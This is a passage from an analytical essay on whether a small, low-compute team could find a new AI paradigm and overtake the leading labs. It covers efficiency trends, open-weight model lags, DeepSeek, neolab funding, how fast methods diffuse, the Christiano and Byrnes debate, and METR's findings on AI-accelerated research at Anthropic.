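A start-up could therefore repeat today's $100 million result on a $1 million budget within about three and a half years, even at the slowest rate. A group with $10,000 would wait twice as long at any of these rates.

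The last column is the least reliable because the rates come mainly from models that cost millions of dollars to train, and Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the biggest improvements help much less in small runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which a better algorithm adds nothing unless the developer has enough training compute to use it. In that case, the cost would stop falling well before it reached $10,000. The table also covers only the final training run, which accounted for between a tenth and a quarter of research computing at the companies with published figures.

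### Cheaper for followers, better for leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why cheaper training doesn't by itself let small developers overtake large ones. They write a model's performance p as a function of the money i spent on computing:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. This is called the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, so the developers with the largest budgets reach levels nobody has reached before. This is called the performance effect.

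Suppose a university group can spend $1 million on a training run, a start-up $100 million and a giant $10 billion, and better methods cut the cost of training a given capability 6-fold each year for all of them. After 2.6 years, the university can train what the start-up could at the beginning, and the start-up can train what the giant could. The giant can train a model that would have cost $1 trillion at the beginning. Their budgets still differ by the same factors, so any new ability will probably appear at the giant first. If the giant also raises its spending faster than the others, it pulls further ahead.

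Pilz and colleagues describe several conditions that would change this. If performance has a ceiling, followers catch up completely. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that bigger budgets barely improved them. AGI might have such a ceiling for some purposes, since a system that does a job well may be as useful to its owner as one that does it brilliantly. But when developers compete directly, as in trading, even a small lead can be worth a lot. Leaders may also keep their best methods secret, which slows the access effect, or release a model's parameters, so others needn't train it at all.

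### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models provide a test of how fast this cost falls, because many of their developers have much less computing power than the leading companies. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight model lagged behind the best model overall, counting back to the most recent date when the best model overall was not significantly better than that open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. The average difference in score was 8 points, compared with about 7 in the earlier period.

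The four-month figure favors open models, because it counts one as having caught up if the difference in scores could be due to chance. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. The best score rises by about 14 points a year, so a gap of 8 points represents almost seven months of progress. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports most recent lags of six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly. All of these estimates use, at least in part, tests that developers can prepare for, except where the tests are private.

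This record shows both effects. Developers with modest computing power reach the leaders' earlier level within a year, but by then the leaders have moved on. An average lag of a few months also hides how the gap opens and closes. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one leading company makes an advance and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. The first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, though this measures the time between a new kind of model and its first open equivalent, not the time to reach equal scores.

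Open-weight developers, however, are much better funded than a small independent team. Meta built the open model that eventually matched GPT-4, and the Chinese companies spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year on research computing. Their record is good evidence about well-funded followers but much weaker evidence about a dozen people with a few graphics cards. Such a group could still download an open model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the leading models of a year earlier or less. But that finding is about running someone else's model, which costs much less than building one.

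### What DeepSeek did with less computing power

DeepSeek's models of 2024 and 2025 are the usual example of a company with little computing power catching up. These are Epoch AI's figures for them and for some American models:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
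| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |

Three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, the updated R1 matched it with an eighth of the computing power. At recent rental prices, a final training run of DeepSeek's size costs a few million dollars, excluding experiments, failed runs and staff. If DeepSeek's research followed the same pattern as OpenAI's, MiniMax's and Z.ai's, the whole programme cost several times more.

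DeepSeek's score rose 13 points in the year between V3 and V3.2, with only about 27% more training compute. Much of the gain probably came from reasoning training, which V3 didn't have, and from the longer answers it produces. OpenAI had shown that reasoning training worked a few months before V3 came out. Epoch AI's newsletter concludes that DeepSeek's speed in catching up with o1 is less mysterious if methods improve several times a year, especially if DeepSeek also learned from other companies' models.

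DeepSeek is strong evidence for the access effect, but it isn't an example of a group with less computing power taking the lead. Its V3.2 model scored about 7 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the same month.

### A trend that everyone shares and a jump that one group owns

A 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues shows why a steady trend doesn't help a small developer overtake a large one. On their scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and better methods would have supplied about 0.3 units of that with no increase in computing power. A developer that kept up with every new method but never bought more chips would fall behind by about 0.25 units a year. After two years, the gap would be almost as large as the one between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

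To overtake its competitors, a small team needs an improvement that they don't have. If it has a thousandth of a large firm's computing power, its method must be 1,000 times as efficient as the firm's just to match it. That equals almost four years of the whole industry's progress if efficiency improves 6-fold a year, or two and a half years if it improves 16-fold. Faster industry progress makes a 1,000-fold improvement look less extraordinary, but it also means that the firm's own methods will improve 1,000-fold sooner.

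Developers differ in efficiency at any given time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that shared improvements made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period it covers, while the computing power needed for a given capability differed between developers by a factor of up to 61. So private know-how can improve efficiency more than years of public progress. But the 61-fold gap is between the most and least efficient developers, and a small team would have to beat the most efficient ones. The same study attributes progress at the frontier mainly to computing power, which grew almost 5,000-fold, and finds that better techniques mattered most for models below the frontier.

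A smooth trend doesn't rule out sudden leaps either. Gundlach and colleagues, who traced most of the measured gain in efficiency up to 2023 to the transformer, describe progress as long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture. The transformer was introduced in 2017, but its gains could look like years of steady progress as developers scaled it up. Extending the pre-2017 trend would not have predicted it, and today's rates are no better a guide to the next such idea.

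To match the leaders, a team with a thousandth of their computing power would need a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency, about 13 times the transformer's 77-fold advantage at 2017 computing budgets. The gain would also have to work at the team's small budget.

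## Startups founded to find a new paradigm

Since 2024, investors have put billions of dollars into companies that well-known researchers founded to look for better methods than the leading developers use. The press calls these companies neolabs. They usually put long-term research before products, and the best-funded have budgets far above a university group's and far below OpenAI's. Not all of them are looking for a new paradigm, so only part of the money they have raised is going into that search.

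### How much money the neolabs have

The Economist counted 29 neolabs that researchers had founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion in total. Fewer than 35% of them, or at most ten companies, had a commercial offering, and only slightly more than half had published any code. Singh reported these figures in October 2026 in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence*.

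Other counts differ a lot. Radical Ventures, an investment firm that owns stakes in several neolabs, counts more than 40, which raised $40 billion over three years. *The Virgin Unicorns*, a May 2026 column by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, covers only twelve AI labs with nothing to sell. These had raised more than $29 billion and had a combined valuation close to $130 billion.

One company, Project Prometheus, accounts for much of the difference. Jeff Bezos and Vik Bajaj founded it in 2025, and it had raised $16.2 billion by the time of the column. Safe Superintelligence has raised $8 billion by The Economist's figures. Together they raised more than The Economist's total for all 29 companies, so that total must leave out some of the funding of at least one of them.

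Radical Ventures puts the neolabs that pursue general intelligence at $15 billion, the most relevant figure for the small-team claim. The table compares it with what larger companies raise and spend.

| Money | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neolabs pursuing general intelligence | $15 billion | All funding so far | Radical Ventures |
| All neolabs | $40 billion | Three years | Radical Ventures |
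| OpenAI's spending on computing power | About $50 billion | 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Funding of the frontier labs | Nearly $400 billion | All funding so far | Radical Ventures |
| Capital spending on AI, all firms | Close to $1 trillion | One year | Epoch AI |

All the money the neolabs raised in three years would cover about two weeks of the world's capital spending on AI. Those pursuing general intelligence have raised less than a third of what OpenAI alone committed to computing power for 2026.

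Investors often answer that OpenAI and Anthropic also began as small groups of researchers, and Radical Ventures calls them "existence proofs". Between OpenAI's founding in 2015 and the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the two companies together raised $5.3 billion, less than Safe Superintelligence alone has raised. Their success is good evidence that a new organisation can reach the frontier, but weaker evidence that it can do so with a new method, because OpenAI bet on scaling the transformer, which came from Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI with the same belief in scaling. Reaching the frontier was also much cheaper then. At the rental prices used earlier, GPT-4's final training run would cost about $15 million today, and a run of the size estimated for Anthropic's Mythos would cost about $700 million.

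Most of the money is recent. According to Radical Ventures, neolabs raised roughly $37 billion in a single year. Many of them have had little time to use it, so it isn't surprising that they have little to show.

### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the best-known neolab, and its co-founder Ilya Sutskever has argued more publicly than any other neolab founder for new ideas over scale. He started it in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple. Their founding statement, quoted in Fortune (2024), described building a safe superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks, as the company's "sole focus". SSI had no product by February 2025, and according to Fortune (2025), by then it was promising on its website to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

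Sutskever has said more about the goal than the method. He told Patel that he imagines a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a system that knows rather little at release but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Its release would include a period of trial and error on the job. He also wants the first such systems to care about sentient life. SSI's approach rests on ideas about why people generalise better than models do, which he described in November 2025 as promising but still to be tested. He reported "quite good progress" over the previous year but gave no results.

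Few people work at Safe Superintelligence (SSI). The encyclopedia entry *Safe Superintelligence* lists 50 employees in July 2025, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports more than 50 a year later, in offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. The company's funding has grown much faster than its staff. It raised $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion.

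In July 2026 Nvidia announced an investment in Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and a long-term partnership with the company. NVIDIA (2026) did not state the amount, but it-daily's *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence* cites reports by Reuters and Bloomberg, based on people familiar with the deal, that put it at about $5 billion. That would bring SSI's total funding to $8 billion, the figure Singh takes from The Economist. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gives a compatible total of more than $7 billion. The total is uncertain mostly because Nvidia's share is undisclosed.

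SSI expects Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips to increase its computing power tenfold, and it-daily reports that the company plans to reach that level within twelve months. SSI hasn't published its starting point. If it had spent half of its first $3 billion on computing over two years, or $750 million a year, ten times as much computing at the same price would cost $7.5 billion a year, almost everything it has raised. So SSI probably started from much less than $750 million a year, unless the new chips are far cheaper per operation or it is counting on more money.

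Even so, SSI can now afford to test ideas properly. If it spent $5 billion on computing and divided it as OpenAI did in 2024, about $480 million would go to final training runs, which would buy 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than xAI used for Grok 4. The rest would pay for the fifty-idea screening described earlier many times over.

The deal suggests that Sutskever's idea, if it works, will need far more computing power than a basement project could have. When Gross left in July 2025, Sutskever wrote in SSI's *Updates* (2025), "We have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do." A year later he said that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up" and that a big Nvidia computer would make this possible. Tenfold growth from a modest base is still consistent with his view that a company can prove a new idea without the largest scale.

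### The model that investors expected in August 2026

In August 2026 a rumour spread that SSI was about to release its first model. None of it came from SSI. 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, traces how it arose:

1. In early August Gavin Baker, the founder of the investment firm Atreides Management, said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month.
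2. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just received access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. He didn't name the developer.
3. On the same day Andrew Curran, who writes about AI news, passed on a claim that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. He said that he had not verified it.

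Globes then reported that the launch would come by early the following week. The newspaper said experts believed that SSI's model could update its weights while reading a document. It also said a researcher in Toronto had written that a model from an anonymous company knew everything he had written in 15 years. Neither claim would establish a new paradigm, because test-time training already changes a model's weights as it reads, and an ordinary model that can search his old writing could give the same impression.

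SSI did not launch anything in August, and FutureSearch (2026), which publishes forecasts, found that as of 14 November it had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in the 29 months since its founding. In early December, Zvi still called OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model in *AI #197*, so a major SSI release in between is very unlikely, though a small demonstration could have attracted less notice.

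There was reason for doubt at the time, because SSI had said only a month earlier that it needed a big computer to scale up its research and expected to have one within a year. A strong model in August would have had to come from the hardware SSI already owned. Baker may have been wrong, SSI may have changed its mind, or Casado may have been writing about another company's model. Baker and Casado both work for firms that own part of SSI, which is a reason to discount what they say but not proof that either invented anything.

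FutureSearch gave an 8% chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026, and a 42% chance that nothing would appear by the end of 2028. It considered a research publication or a demonstration the most likely form of a first release. On another page, FutureSearch points out that learning well from few examples might not lift a model into the top five on an index it describes as weighted towards coding and agents. A real advance might therefore look unimpressive at first, and SSI would have to show it on tests of learning itself.

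### Other companies and their bets

Most other neolabs that reject the current recipe are making a more specific bet than SSI has disclosed. For some, the best public evidence comes from work the founders did at a large company before they left.

Yann LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), is pursuing world models. Radical Ventures lists it among the companies that have raised at least $1 billion in a single round. V-JEPA 2, from LeCun's time at Meta, is still the strongest demonstration of AMI's general approach. If AMI spent half of $1 billion on computing, it could buy about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the same rental prices. That is 1.4 times the computing used in Grok 4's final training run, but it would have to cover all of AMI's experiments as well as its final runs. It would be ample for a method that needs as little computing as V-JEPA 2, but not nearly enough to compete on scale.

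David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, which has also raised a billion-dollar round, is betting on reinforcement learning in simulators. In Radical Ventures' summary of the argument, language models compress and recombine what people already know and can't discover anything new, while agents that get feedback from a game, an equation or a molecule could go further. AlphaZero is still the best evidence for this method. The Riemann proof has made the claim about language models harder to defend. Silver's company also still needs a way for agents to learn where no simple score exists.

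Radical Ventures groups Flapping Airplanes with Logical Intelligence as companies that work on energy-based models. Such a model gives a score, called the energy, to a complete proposed answer y to a question x, and it looks for the answer with the lowest score:

ŷ = argmin E(x, y)

Suppose a conference organiser must schedule talks A, B and C for the morning or the afternoon. A and B have the same speaker, B and C need the same room, and a schedule's energy is its number of clashes. Only two of the 2³ = 8 possible schedules have an energy of 0, the ones with A and C in one half of the day and B in the other. A model that writes one token at a time might begin with "A morning, B morning", which creates a clash before it has placed C. An energy-based model compares complete schedules, so it doesn't commit to early choices in this way.

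An energy-based model has to search for its answer. Thirty talks with two options each have 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible schedules, so the model needs a way to find a good one without trying them all. For most questions, nobody can define the energy by counting clashes, so a network has to learn it from examples, and how much data that takes is again a question. Reasoning models also draft an answer, find a clash and try again, which removes part of the energy-based model's advantage. The approach is most attractive for problems in which every constraint must hold, such as checking a design. Its benefit for open-ended work is less clear.

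François Chollet's Ndea is built around the program search he favours for ARC-AGI. Outside grid puzzles, that search needs a strong neural network to guide it, and Ndea would have to beat the companies that have the best networks.

Engram is a neolab with a narrower aim. Its founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, want to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, so that the model knows a company as well as someone who has worked there for several years. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, they consider memory, not intelligence, to be the main bottleneck, and they imagine that everyone will have a model that never stops training. Engram could succeed as a business without producing AGI, but it would still have to deal with catastrophic forgetting.

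Inception Labs develops diffusion language models. Radical Ventures' partners argue in *Conversation on The Rise of NeoLabs* that large labs are unlikely to pursue these models because their work on left-to-right models is so productive. This is one of the better general arguments for neolabs, since a company that earns billions of dollars from one design has little reason to spend heavily on a rival that starts out worse. But Google built an experimental diffusion model for text in 2025, so large firms at least look at such ideas and can return to them quickly.

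Some of these startups are also pursuing the same idea. Radical Ventures lists companies, including Recursive and Inherent, that want models to improve their own design. Sutskever told Patel that AI developers had become locked into the idea of self-improving AI because there are "fewer ideas than companies". Forty neolabs therefore have far fewer than forty independent chances of finding a new paradigm.

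### Thinking Machines

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. It aims to build AI that extends human will and judgement, and its product, Tinker, lets researchers and developers fine-tune models. Neither the aim nor the product depends on the current approach to AI reaching its limits. The company appears in the same lists as SSI because Murati is well known and the company is new, so a count of neolabs includes both companies that depend on the current approach reaching its limits and companies that don't.

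Its plans for computing power resemble a large developer's. In March 2026, LatestLY reported, it announced an agreement with Nvidia to deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia says that the systems will support the training of frontier models, that deployment should begin early in 2027, and that it has made a significant investment in the company. One gigawatt is more than three times what xAI's Colossus drew in the period when it trained Grok 4. A company with that much computing power can compete using existing methods, so we would learn little from its success about whether insight can replace scale.

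### In what sense these companies are small

The leading neolabs are small and work outside the largest firms, but they have substantial computing power. SSI has raised about $160 million per employee. Radical Ventures says that computing usually takes well over half of a neolab's spending, and that neolabs are now limited more by access to guaranteed multi-year computing capacity than by money. Most of them therefore can't test the basement scenario, because any of them would use a large cluster if it could get one.

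Their independence also has limits. Nvidia invests in more of these companies than any venture firm, and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is an investor in SSI. More than 40 neolab founders came from DeepMind, more than from the other three leading labs combined. They bring years of experience gained using their former employer's computing power. The teams closest to being outsiders are a smaller group from Stanford, MIT, Oxford and other universities, some of whose founders have never worked in industry.

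### What investors' money does and doesn't show

A valuation of $32 billion may look like a vote of confidence in SSI's science. It implies much less than that. Suppose that a successful neolab would be worth $500 billion, in line with the hundreds of billions at which Radical Ventures says investors value OpenAI and Anthropic, and that a failed one would be worth nothing. An investor who buys at $32 billion breaks even if the chance of success is

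32 / 500 ≈ 6%

and needs a somewhat higher chance if later funding rounds dilute the stake. Investors can therefore pay such a price while they expect the company to fail. Radical Ventures says as much: most neolabs will not reach the frontier, but one that does could pay for all the others. On the same assumptions, the twelve companies in *The Virgin Unicorns* would together have about a one in four chance of producing a single $500 billion company. That company wouldn't have to find a new paradigm to be worth so much.

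Nvidia's stake in SSI is better evidence, because Nvidia saw the company's research before investing. But Nvidia also sells chips, and Globes expects the investment to return to it as orders for processors. Suppose SSI spends $4 billion of the $5 billion on Nvidia chips that cost $1 billion to make. Nvidia would then be only $2 billion out of pocket for a $5 billion stake, so it could invest with much less confidence in SSI than an ordinary investor would need. This discount disappears if Nvidia could have sold the same chips to someone else, which seems likely while advanced packaging and memory are scarce. The investment is therefore a real bet by a well-informed company, but it is much weaker evidence than a published result would be.

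Claims also tend to grow as they are repeated. Nvidia's announcement says that SSI has been advancing "a new research direction" and mentions no results, but SiliconANGLE, reporting on the same announcement, wrote that Nvidia credited SSI with significant research milestones. Sutskever's view of research makes such claims harder for outsiders to judge. He told Patel that a researcher needs a strong belief, based on beauty, simplicity and the right inspiration from the brain, to carry on when experiments contradict it, because the cause may be a bug. That is reasonable advice if the idea is right, but a researcher with a wrong idea could follow it for years, and investors who haven't seen the experiments couldn't tell whether the idea was right.

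### Departures, sales and changes of plan

SSI has already loosened its plan. When Patel asked whether it still meant to go straight to superintelligence, with no products on the way, Sutskever answered "maybe". He said the plan might change because the research could take a long time and because people need to see powerful AI in use to understand it. He expects a system that learns as well as a person to take 5 to 20 years, which means 2030 at the earliest. If SSI spent $2 billion a year, $8 billion would last four years, so it might need more money, or something to sell, even if the research takes only five years. Globes reports that some investors are already pressing him to show progress towards a launch.

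Gross's departure shows how larger companies can break up a neolab. Sutskever says SSI was raising money at the $32 billion valuation when Meta offered to buy it. He refused, and Gross was the only person to leave SSI for Meta. Companies with less funding find such offers harder to refuse. Radical Ventures reports that incumbents offer some researchers ten times their pay. It also says the large labs' coding products overtook Magic and Poolside, two start-ups that built models for programming.

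Investors who know these companies expect many more to fall short. In a press report that Low (2026) reposted, Ashu Garg of Foundation Capital predicted that the vast majority would end up with something "just incrementally better" than the alternatives, which he thinks is worth nothing. He is describing commercial failure, but a lab could go out of business with a good idea that someone else later develops.

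Radical Ventures' middle scenario, in which a neolab neither reaches the frontier nor collapses, may be the most important forecast for the small-team claim. A cloud company, a leading lab or a large software firm buys the neolab for its researchers and inventions, or hires the team and leaves investors with a company that has lost its team. Radical Ventures warns that the number of likely buyers is shrinking and that regulators are looking harder at such deals. If a sale goes through, a large company will scale the new idea, even if a small group found it.

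## Whether a small team could stay ahead, and how many would follow

If a small group found a far better method and showed that it worked, its lead would depend on effective compute, which is the efficiency of its method (E) multiplied by its computing power (C). A large firm has far more C, so the group would lead only if its advantage in E were larger than the firm's advantage in C, and only until the firm learned the method too. Whether the lead mattered would depend on what the new system could do before then.

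### How copying reverses a lead

If a small team has a thousandth of a large firm's computing power and a method 100 times as efficient, its effective compute is 100 × 1/1,000 = 0.1 of the firm's. If the method is 10,000 times as efficient, the team has ten times the firm's effective compute. Once the firm adopts the same method, only the hardware difference remains, and the firm has 1,000 times the team's effective compute.

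| Efficiency of the team's method, relative to the firm's | Before the firm learns it | After the firm learns it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 10 times behind | 1,000 times behind |
| 1,000 times | Level | 1,000 times behind |
| 10,000 times | 10 times ahead | 1,000 times behind |
| 1 million times | 1,000 times ahead | 1,000 times behind |

A bigger discovery gives the team a bigger lead but no protection once the firm has it.

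The firm could also catch up without copying anything. If its training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year and its methods become 3 to 10 times as efficient each year, its effective compute will grow 12- to 50-fold a year, enough to close a tenfold gap in 7 to 11 months. The team can improve too, and it could raise money with a convincing result. Ten times more chips would turn a tenfold lead into a hundredfold one. But the team would have to show investors the result, and word might then reach its competitors.

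These ratios assume that the old and new methods have equally steep curves. If the new curve is twice as steep, as in the earlier example, a thousandfold advantage in hardware helps as much under the new method as a millionfold advantage did under the old. A new paradigm in the strict sense would then give the largest firms a bigger advantage than the current one does.

If a cheap training run were enough to produce AGI, hardware would matter less for training but would still limit how many copies an owner could run. In practice, an H100 is about eight times as fast as the gaming graphics card that Byrnes thinks one human-level AI needs. If memory allowed, a team with ten H100s could run about 80 human-level AIs, and a firm with 200,000 could run about 1.6 million.

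### How fast methods spread

Google published the transformer, but OpenAI turned the design into ChatGPT. This shows how quickly a rival can use an idea that nobody tries to hide.

Reasoning models are a better test because OpenAI kept o1's training method secret, and DeepSeek still released R1 about four months after o1-preview. It is unclear how much of the method DeepSeek had already worked out, but a well-equipped competitor needed only months after seeing that the approach worked.

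Catching up took longer when it required scale. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. A method that needs little computing power would remove that delay, so a small team's breakthrough might spread faster than GPT-4's abilities did.

Some know-how stays private. Developers differ in efficiency by a factor of up to 61, and companies clearly value secrecy. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, studied research at Anthropic in 2026, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that publishing exactly what drives the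 company's progress "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

A small, secretive team could probably hide its method while it worked, since a few dozen people can keep a secret better than thousands. Secrecy would be harder once the team wanted customers or partners. Demonstrating an ability that no other system has would show every large firm that the ability is possible and give it a reason to look for it. AI systems should shorten that search, because reproducing a known result is a better-defined task than finding a new one, and current models do best on well-defined tasks. Next time, a rival may therefore need less than the four months that separated o1-preview and R1.

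### If scaling stalled and every firm turned to research

Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten makes a related argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). In one reader's summary, the big labs are content to scale for now, but if the gains run out, they can all switch to intensive research at the same time and will find a new paradigm if one exists.

The funding gap supports him. If OpenAI spent a third of its 2026 computing budget on experiments, that would exceed everything the neolabs pursuing general intelligence have raised so far. A stall would also free researchers and chips now devoted to the next scaled-up model.

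Another reader offered continual learning as an example of an idea that firms may have neglected for commercial reasons. A company that trains a new model every couple of months gains little from it, because each customer's copy would learn different things and have to start again at the next upgrade. If new models stopped getting much better, a copy that had learned its customer's business would become more attractive. On this account, the large firms could pursue continual learning but have better uses for their staff for now.

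While scaling works, the large firms leave other methods alone, but their systems keep improving and may reach AGI first. Once scaling stops working, the firms start looking for other methods too. A small team's best chance is therefore to find the new method early and be nearly finished by then.

The argument is weaker if more money doesn't help find the missing idea. The Riemann hypothesis, Byrnes's example of such a problem, has remained unproved for more than 160 years. If the new method is similarly hard to find, ten thousand researchers who share the same training and assumptions may all miss it. But the large firms' record supports Alexander, because one of them found reasoning training. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* cites the scaling of reinforcement learning as a paradigm that AI companies discovered and that raised abilities with a fraction of their total training compute.

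### Christiano's case against a sudden leap

Byrnes reports in *Foom & Doom 1* that Paul Christiano doubts a small group could leap far ahead of everyone else, because a worse version of a technology usually comes first. An AI has advantages over a person, such as running faster, being larger and working as many copies. Developers could use these to make up for their system's weaknesses before it matches a human brain. The new paradigm would then become useful while it was still clumsy and expensive, and large firms would notice it and invest.

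Christiano expects the same gradual pattern in the wider economy. He has predicted that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever sustained, so the change would be obvious.

A long comment under Byrnes's post applies this reasoning to a brain-like method. Its writer expects the first working versions to be much less efficient than the brain, perhaps by a factor of a thousand. By the estimate used earlier, a human lifetime of learning takes about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so an early version would need

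1,000 × 3 × 10²³ = 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is a little less than xAI used for Grok 4, and would cost about $200 million at recent rental prices. A large firm could pay for it as soon as the method worked at all. A group with $200,000 would have to wait until the method became a thousand times as efficient, which would take two and a half to four years at the rates of progress given earlier. The writer expects that, in the meantime, somebody with a big cluster will train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

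I find this the most convincing argument against the basement scenario, but it holds only if somebody recognises the early version as promising and is willing to spend $200 million on it. A method that does nothing impressive at small scale would look like many ideas that failed.

### Byrnes's answer

Byrnes guesses that the new paradigm will need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from first looking impressive to outperforming people at nearly everything. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario by forecasters in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. He thinks it could take anywhere from zero to two years of calendar time, and that a single training run might do it in a week.

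His main reason is that a brain-like system would have to learn language and reasoning almost from nothing, so most of the difficult work would come before anyone was impressed. Language models, by contrast, became useful early because they imitate human writing, which also makes their abilities slow to rise above it. Byrnes compares a brain-like system to AlphaZero, which needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and little more to become far better than any person.

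He also challenges Christiano's supporters to say what would slow the system down. If its speed, size and number of copies are all easy to increase, something else must be holding it back. That obstacle would have to let the system do impressive things but keep it below superhuman level even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one. He adds that neuroscientists have published around 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, so once someone understood its general design, engineers could look up the remaining tricks.

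The long comment proposes efficiency as an obstacle. Its writer also points out that one could explain the core of a modern language model in a 30-page guide, yet getting from there to today's models took years, so a simple core doesn't mean a short project. Developers could also combine the new method with imitation by training a brain-like system on huge amounts of text. The system would then become useful earlier, at a lower level of capability, as Christiano expects.

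The two sides also disagree about what AlphaZero shows. The comment estimates that ten times more computing power moved AlphaZero up by 2 to 4 standard deviations on the scale of human Go players. If a skilled player is 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman system is 7.5 above it, the gap is 5.5, and crossing it takes roughly 30 to 300 times more computing power. For general abilities near the level of the best humans, the writer expects only 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. The same gap would then take

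10^(5.5/1.2) ≈ 38,000 times more computing power.

If a small team had trained a skilled system on ten H100s, a factor of 30 to 300 would mean renting 300 to 3,000 chips for a run of the same length, which a start-up could afford. A factor of 38,000 would mean 380,000 chips, which only the largest firms have. Both figures rest on rough judgements about how human ability varies, and Go may be a poor guide to anything else.

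Byrnes's own figure also supports his opponents' case in one respect. Thirty person-years would take a team of ten three years. A firm that moved 300 researchers onto the problem could in theory finish in about five weeks, though research rarely divides up that neatly. If little work remains, anyone who knows what to do could finish it quickly, so the small team would still need to work in secret or be so close to finishing that nobody could react.

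### Whether AI systems at large firms would find it first

Large firms now use AI systems in their own research, which could help them find a new paradigm before a small group does. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic is the best outside evidence of how much this helps. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

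METR also made a more cautious overall estimate of about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

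Some of the uncertainty comes from choices in the analysis. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other laboratories, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one treats the benchmarks. The redactions also keep outsiders from checking the most important evidence. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR departed from Anthropic's account, concluding that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

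Another sceptical view, reported in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (whose author works at OpenAI), is that Anthropic's gains follow its spending on computing power, which is growing even faster. METR's confident finding doesn't fully answer this objection because it concerns training compute, and extra chips for experiments could also speed up progress.

In a search for a new paradigm, the kind of help AI gives matters more than the overall speedup. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists them and rarely makes fully independent contributions. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as seeing signs that this will change soon. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, but the search for an unknown principle of learning is very poorly specified.

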